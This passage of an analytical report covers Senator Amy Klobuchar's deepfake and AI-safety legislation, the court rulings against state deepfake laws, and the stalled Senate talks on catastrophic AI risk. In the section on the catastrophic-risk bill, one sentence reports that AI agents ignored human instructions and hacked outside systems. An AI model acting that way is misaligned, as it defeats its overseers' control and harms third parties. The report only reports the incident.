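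The ruling is worse for the labelling bill, which Klobuchar considered the safer of the two. California defended its disclaimer on parody by comparing it with disclosure rules in campaign finance. Mendez rejected the comparison because satire is creative work, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". In many of the plaintiffs' videos, the required text would have filled the screen. Klobuchar had told the Senate that labels would "especially help in cases of parody", but Mendez's objection is strongest in those cases. A short notice on an ordinary campaign ad should be easier to defend. But Mendez held that even a purely factual disclosure faces strict scrutiny if the speech isn't commercial, so Supreme Court support for disclosure doesn't guarantee that such a notice would be upheld.

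Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, that required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. That conflict is less of a problem for Klobuchar, because Congress can change Section 230. California has appealed, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) asks the appeals court to uphold the ruling. Ari Cohn, the sceptical witness from Klobuchar's 2023 hearing, is counsel on the brief.

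Hawaii was one of the states Klobuchar listed in July 2024. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" because the law restricted political speech based on its content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The Montana case is closer to Klobuchar's own examples. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes how Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent out campaign material with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags. Like the picture of Trump and Fauci, the images showed candidates doing something that might lose them votes. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the political committee accused of breaking the law, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

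Minnesota's law, which is tougher than Klobuchar's bill, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or affect the result. Kohls and Franson asked the courts to suspend the law while their case continued, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the judges held that Kohls had no standing because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the law. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label, but she had waited 16 months to sue. The judges declined to offer "guidance" on whether the law is constitutional, so Klobuchar can't cite the decision as proof that such laws are valid.

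The decision complicates her two levels. If a label stops a video from being a deepfake, the same video can be legal in Kohls's post and possibly criminal in Franson's. Her ban might work similarly, because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and a clear label affects that. Kohls's lawyers dispute the court's reading. In its petition for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) points out that the word "parody" appears in the video's title and not in the video itself, while the law's only test is how realistic the video is.

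The Eighth Circuit denied the rehearing. X's separate challenge also continues, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota has asked a judge to dismiss the latest version. In August 2026 a different panel of the Eighth Circuit (2026) sided with people who feared prosecution under another Minnesota law for saying that certain felons cannot vote. The ruling suggests that Minnesota will have to work hard to defend criminal penalties for political speech, though the case did not involve deepfakes.

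### Punishing deception whatever the technology

Fischer said in committee that campaigns could already use state law to get fraudulent and defamatory ads removed "whether or not those ads were created using AI", and perhaps faster than under Klobuchar's bills. Klobuchar's reply on the floor gave this some support, because it showed that a state was already pursuing the culprits in her best example without her bill. She cited the robocall as a reason for a federal ban, then added that New Hampshire's Republican attorney general was investigating and that a case was under way there.

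A general rule against deception is attractive because it would cover cloned voices, human impersonators and misleading edits, and legislators wouldn't have to define AI. Minnesota's law partly follows this approach because it includes a test of how realistic a recording is.

But a general ban on deceptive political ads would restrict far more speech than Klobuchar's bill does. It could cover selective quotation and misleading edits, which campaigns of both parties have used for decades, and judges would have to decide how much distortion is too much. Limiting the ban to invented words and actions is one way to keep it narrow.

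Mendez suggested limiting the law to demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, however people make them. This is probably the safest law to defend in court, since the facts are easy to check and the harm is clear. But it wouldn't have helped Warren or Trump, because neither fake was about how to vote. Congress could pass this rule and still consider a separate one against impersonating candidates.

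### From passing a law to asking the platforms

In October 2023 Klobuchar hoped the Senate version of Yvette Clarke's disclaimer bill would pass before the end of the year. She told the Associated Press that she wanted platforms to label AI-made ads "on their own while we work on the standard". By March 2024 she was waiting for a framework from Chuck Schumer's bipartisan working group on AI. When Laslo asked whether Federal Election Commission action on deepfakes would solve the problem, she called it "very helpful" but still wanted a bill, "in the package of AI, if not somewhere else".

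In May, Klobuchar wanted the legislation passed before the November election. Others in the Senate had doubts, and NOTUS's *Congress Wrestles With New Election Laws Tackling AI* found nobody entirely confident of meeting that deadline and no backup plan. By the end of July, she was asking for less. She hoped Fischer would agree to "at least" the disclaimers in the fall, and that platforms would have a federal law to cite when they acted against fakes.

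By September neither was likely. Political Wire quoted a Politico report that lawmakers' efforts were "foundering". Politico released Klobuchar's on-stage interview from its AI and Tech Summit that month, and the episode summary said that movement before election day was unlikely.

Around the same time, Klobuchar and Mark Warner wrote to the heads of Meta, X, Alphabet, Twitch and Discord. They told the companies that they were "on the frontlines" and urged them to put more resources into content moderation, according to a release from Klobuchar's office. In 2023 she had asked platforms to fill in until Congress acted, but now their policies were the main protection she could still hope to improve before the vote. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Urge Tech Giants to Address Election Disinformation* (2024), the senators wanted answers by 1 October. That left the companies about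 five weeks to change anything before election day.

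## How her message widened in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024 Klobuchar told the Senate that people were using AI to "deceive voters about candidates from both parties", according to the Congressional Record. At a Senate hearing on deepfakes in May 2025, she talked about singers, grandparents and schoolchildren. She said AI's effect on democracy still concerned her, but was "for a different day and in a different committee".

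The change was partly in emphasis. *Klobuchar Statement on Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Roadmap*, issued by her office the day the Rules Committee approved her election bills in May 2024, already listed protecting people's voice and likeness among her priorities and mentioned accountability for high-risk uses of AI. A new law and a fake of Klobuchar herself helped make these issues more prominent in her message in 2025.

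### The May 2025 hearings

The new law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, sets penalties for publishing intimate images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them once a victim complains. Congress had just passed it when Klobuchar questioned technology executives at the Commerce Committee on 8 May, and President Trump had signed it before the Judiciary subcommittee hearing later that month. She said at both hearings that such images had led to more than 20 suicides of young people in a year, but gave no source for the figure.

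At the Judiciary hearing, Klobuchar said she hoped the TAKE IT DOWN Act would be "a first step", and presented the NO FAKES Act as the next one. Her office's *Klobuchar Opening Remarks and Questions at Judiciary Subcommittee on AI-Generated Deepfakes* records her asking Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, what would happen if Congress stopped there. Glazier called the TAKE IT DOWN Act a great model that "only goes so far", and said NO FAKES would carefully extend it to many other situations.

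Both measures let the person shown demand that a platform remove the material. But a copy of a politician's voice may be satire or criticism, while intimate images published without consent rarely contribute to public debate. Extending the right of removal to such copies therefore brings back the free-speech problem that had held up her election bills.

Many of her examples were scams. She mentioned a fake Al Roker promoting a cure for high blood pressure and a fake Brad Pitt asking for money from a hospital bed. The actress Jamie Lee Curtis had to appeal publicly to Mark Zuckerberg before Meta removed a fake dental advertisement, and Klobuchar said most people "don't have that kind of influence". The husband of Klobuchar's state director had received a call asking for money in what seemed to be the voice of their child, a Marine. The family knew their child couldn't phone from that deployment.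 Klobuchar feared that the next call would reach a grandmother who would believe it and send her life savings.

NO FAKES would do little for that grandmother, because it gives rights to the person whose voice the scammer copied, not the person who loses the money. Klobuchar seemed to recognise this when she asked Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports what federal agencies needed "even outside of this bill". He said the Federal Trade Commission first needed more people, since it had only about 1,200 to cover the whole economy.

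At the Commerce hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that any law could stop people from making deepfakes, because anyone can run openly available models. He thought it was more realistic to limit mass distribution and teach the public what to expect. Klobuchar replied that without enforcement or damages there would be no consequences, according to the transcript from her office. Altman agreed, but added that "bad actors don't always follow the laws". His point about distribution is a reason to prefer NO FAKES to a rule aimed only at a fake's maker, since platforms are much easier to find than anonymous users.

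### The fake video of Klobuchar

On 30 July 2025 Klobuchar and the Republican Marsha Blackburn led a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on data privacy, a calm discussion with five experts. Someone then altered footage of the hearing to make Klobuchar appear to give a crude critique of a jeans advertisement starring the actress Sydney Sweeney and insult the looks of her fellow Democrats. Her mouth moved to the words, and one of her real staff members was standing behind her. Klobuchar told WCCO Radio three weeks after the hearing that when she first saw the clip spreading on X, before she played it, she was pleased that the hearing had done so well.

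She wrote letters and made calls to get the video removed or at least labelled. TikTok took it down. Meta left it up and labelled it as AI-made. X did neither, and suggested that she try to get a Community Note, a correction written by users, but would not help her add one. Klobuchar argued in her essay that X was ignoring its own rule against "inauthentic content" that may deceive people. She wrote in the essay that the video had been viewed more than a million times, and said on WCCO that it had been viewed more than 1.5 million times.

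The NO FAKES Act fitted the video best of the measures she was promoting, but it was still a bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't cover the video because it wasn't an intimate image. Her deepfake ban protects candidates for federal office, but she had won a new six-year Senate term the previous November. Minnesota's law deals with deepfakes about elections or sexual acts, according to CBS News' *Sen. Klobuchar warns of AI's dangers after Sydney Sweeney "deepfake" video surfaces*.

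Her essay appeared in The New York Times on 20 August. She conceded that her own case was far from the worst. An impostor had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact at least three foreign ministers. In Maryland, a cloned recording made a high school principal seem to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and the principal was on leave before anyone proved it false. She also imagined a fake bank executive setting off a bank run and a fake president starting a war. She asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act and, at a minimum, to require labels on content that is substantially AI-generated.

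### Fakes that viewers recognise

Klobuchar had long argued that fakes do harm because people believe them, and in August 2025 she added that they do harm even when viewers know they are fake. In her essay, she wrote that studies have shown such videos leave viewers with "lasting negative views" of the person shown, even if they know the video isn't real. The next day she told WCCO Radio at the Minnesota State Fair, "Even when they think it's fake it alters their image of who you are." Her essay is clearer than the station's write-up, which garbles the research by saying that most people who know a video is fake still believe it is real.

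The essay doesn't name the studies, so readers can't check how big the effect was or how long "lasting" means. A good test would show one group a clearly labelled fake, a second the same fake without a label, and a third nothing, then ask all of them about the person some weeks later. If the first group thought worse of the person than the third did, Klobuchar would be right that recognised fakes do harm. The gap between the first two groups would show how much of the harm a label prevents. Her claim could be true whether labels prevent most of the harm or none of it.

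The claim is believable, at least for some fakes. A fake nude humiliates its victim even if every classmate knows it is fake, which is one reason the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require anyone to be deceived. An absurd joke about jeans may not hurt a senator's reputation in the same way.

If Klobuchar is right, labels protect viewers better than they protect the person shown. Parents who see "altered by AI" on a recording of the school principal have no reason to demand a dismissal, and savers can ignore a labelled video of a failing bank. But the principal and the banker may still lose some respect. Meta's label, which Klobuchar called helpful, would have solved only part of the problem she describes. Her view also goes beyond her deepfake ban, which applies only if a reasonable person would form a false belief or impression.

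On its own, though, the premise would also justify laws against cartoons and comic impressions, which make people think less of politicians, often deliberately, even though everyone knows the scene is invented. A law against recognised fakes therefore needs another reason to treat them differently. NO FAKES provides one by treating a person's voice and face as their property, so copying them without permission is wrong whether or not it fools anyone.

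Klobuchar still supported labels. When the WCCO conversation turned to free speech, she said there was "nothing wrong with requiring" them on substantially altered material, so that a parent could tell "that is not really my son". Some other material, she said, "should just have to come down". She had called for both remedies before, but her reason for removal was now much broader than election deception: "It's lies. It's not really the people and it's gonna result in scams."

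### Whether the video was parody

The video may have been the kind of joke her own ban would exempt. She called its invented remarks "vulgar and absurd", and few people would expect to hear them from a senator at a privacy hearing. A year earlier she had told the Senate that a parody of Kamala Harris should stay legal but carry a disclaimer. By that standard, Meta treated her video correctly and TikTok went too far. But the footage was real, the voice was convincing, and she wrote that some viewers "clearly thought it was real". The absurd remarks make parody the better reading, though a court could disagree. She doesn't discuss the question in her essay, and says only that NO FAKES has exceptions for speech protected by the First Amendment.

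Gizmodo's *Amy Klobuchar Promotes Law Against Deepfakes* questioned why a manipulated video needs a label if most people can tell it is fake. Her claim about recognised fakes partly answers this, but it also implies that a label wouldn't fully work. Gizmodo added that her essay had drawn more attention to the video. Its reporter had trouble finding the post with a million views but found many people reposting the clip.

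The article's more serious objection comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which says NO FAKES would create a new system of censorship. The bill exempts parody, but proving in court that something is parody can be extremely expensive. Someone who made a joke video for fun would probably delete it rather than pay a lawyer, so the exemption may protect film studios better than hobbyists.

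### The NO FAKES Act in 2026

Klobuchar and her cosponsors introduced a revised NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. Anyone who distributes an unauthorised AI copy of a person's voice or likeness could be liable, as could a platform that hosts one knowing it is unauthorised. The revision added a counter-notice procedure for users to contest removals and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. Klobuchar said in the announcement from Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), "We need our laws to be as sophisticated as this quickly advancing technology." The bill's supporters now included YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI, whose chief executive had promised Klobuchar a year earlier only to look at the legislation.

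The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill had eight Republican and seven Democratic cosponsors, and that platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove fakes could face penalties of up to $750,000 per "embodiment" of an unauthorised work. Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla thought the new version was substantially better but wanted its duties fitted more carefully to different kinds of companies.

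NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the bill gave platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content and called the counter-notice system unworkable. NetChoice's members have an interest in avoiding liability, but the point about incentives is sound. A platform gains almost nothing by keeping up one user's joke and could lose a great deal if it misjudges the joke. Counter-notices help users who know about them and are willing to argue. They would also have let the maker of the Klobuchar video claim parody, so even this bill might not have kept the video offline.

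### State laws and federal override

In May 2025, when the House was backing a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, Klobuchar told the Judiciary hearing that she was "very concerned" about it. A year earlier she had said that the country couldn't rely on a patchwork of state laws, but now she saw a use for the patchwork, because companies that dislike it have a reason to help Congress pass a national law. A moratorium would remove that pressure and leave nothing in its place. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the measure from Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

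She returned to the subject in another New York Times essay, for which this report relies on an AI-written summary by the financial data company Quiver. According to the summary, she defended the states' role in setting safety standards while Congress failed to act, and warned that Trump's plan for a single federal rule could undermine existing protections. The summary wrongly calls Trump a former president, so its finer details may also be unreliable.

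Klobuchar is willing to let federal law override state law in some cases. NO FAKES would block future state laws on digital replicas, and the catastrophic-risk bill she was negotiating in 2026 would also have limited the states. Her position makes sense if the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it displaces, which is hard to judge before the text is final.

### The bill on catastrophic risk

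Klobuchar told a Senate hearing that she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, MLex reported. The two had earlier worked on a bill to set basic rules for AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, housing and hiring. The new bill dealt with potential disasters, including the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was the third negotiator.

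Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that pressure for a law had grown after AI agents ignored human instructions and hacked outside systems. The Senate proposal would apply only to the most capable models. Developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

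Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable". This matters as much here as the meaning of "materially deceptive" does in her election bill, because a company can't comply confidently with a standard it doesn't understand.

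In a statement to Reuters, Klobuchar said she was working towards "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models", and that developers would have to work with government experts to "verify and test models". She supported testing by someone other than the developer, but didn't say there how likely she thinks a catastrophe is or which risks worry her most.

The plan met resistance from several sides. Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal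 testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They did not, and by 29 September the talks were at a standstill. According to Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with the AI company Anthropic had put a near-deal on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. There is no sign that the senators have introduced the bill since, and Klobuchar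 has until early January to help pass it.

Her proposals now differ widely in whom they protect and when the law steps in.

| Measure | Who is protected | Who must comply | Remedy | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake ban | Candidates for federal office | Anyone who knowingly spreads a deceptive fake to influence an election or raise money | Court order or damages | Committee approval in 2024, reintroduced in 2025 |
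| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People shown in intimate images | Publishers and platforms | Criminal penalties, removal within 48 hours | Law since May 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act | Anyone whose voice or likeness AI copies | Distributors and platforms | Removal and financial penalties | Committee approval in June 2026 |
| Catastrophic-risk proposal | The general public | Developers of the most advanced models | Testing, proof of precautions, a possible block on release | Negotiations only |

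Klobuchar wanted victims of election fakes to be able to act after publication, but she wants the government to act on catastrophic risks before products are released. That is sensible because the harm from a biological attack can't be undone, though it also gives officials much more power over products that may never hurt anyone.

She still prefers to have Republican partners, but she finds them more easily on some subjects than on others. Cruz opposed her election bills in 2024, then wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with her and joined the talks on catastrophic risk. He had free-speech concerns about NO FAKES. His record suggests that Republicans more readily support bills that avoid political speech.

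She also kept praising AI. At the Commerce hearing she mentioned the Mayo Clinic, in her home state, and the hope of solving rare diseases. On WCCO, just after describing the deepfake of her, she said AI was "gonna cure diseases" and "do some incredible stuff". She complained that other democracies were writing rules while the United States held back because some technology companies objected.

### AI in the campaign for governor

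As a candidate for governor, Klobuchar talked about AI's effects on work and electricity bills. In an August 2026 radio interview (Coen, 2026, *Amy Klobuchar comments on plans if elected governor*), she proposed doubling apprenticeships and training more people for "AI proof jobs, like healthcare". She said data centres, the large computing sites that AI depends on, raised people's electricity rates and had hurt the environment. She called for local control and objected to the non-disclosure agreements that keep residents "in the dark" about new projects.

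That objection became a campaign promise to prohibit local governments from signing such agreements with technology companies over proposed data centres. MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar has a long list of campaign promises* (2026) counts it among at least 140. The ban would take a choice away from local officials, but residents can hardly exercise local control over a project they don't know about. Her party is due to control both chambers of the Minnesota legislature next year, so this promise may be easier to keep than anything she proposed on AI in the Senate.
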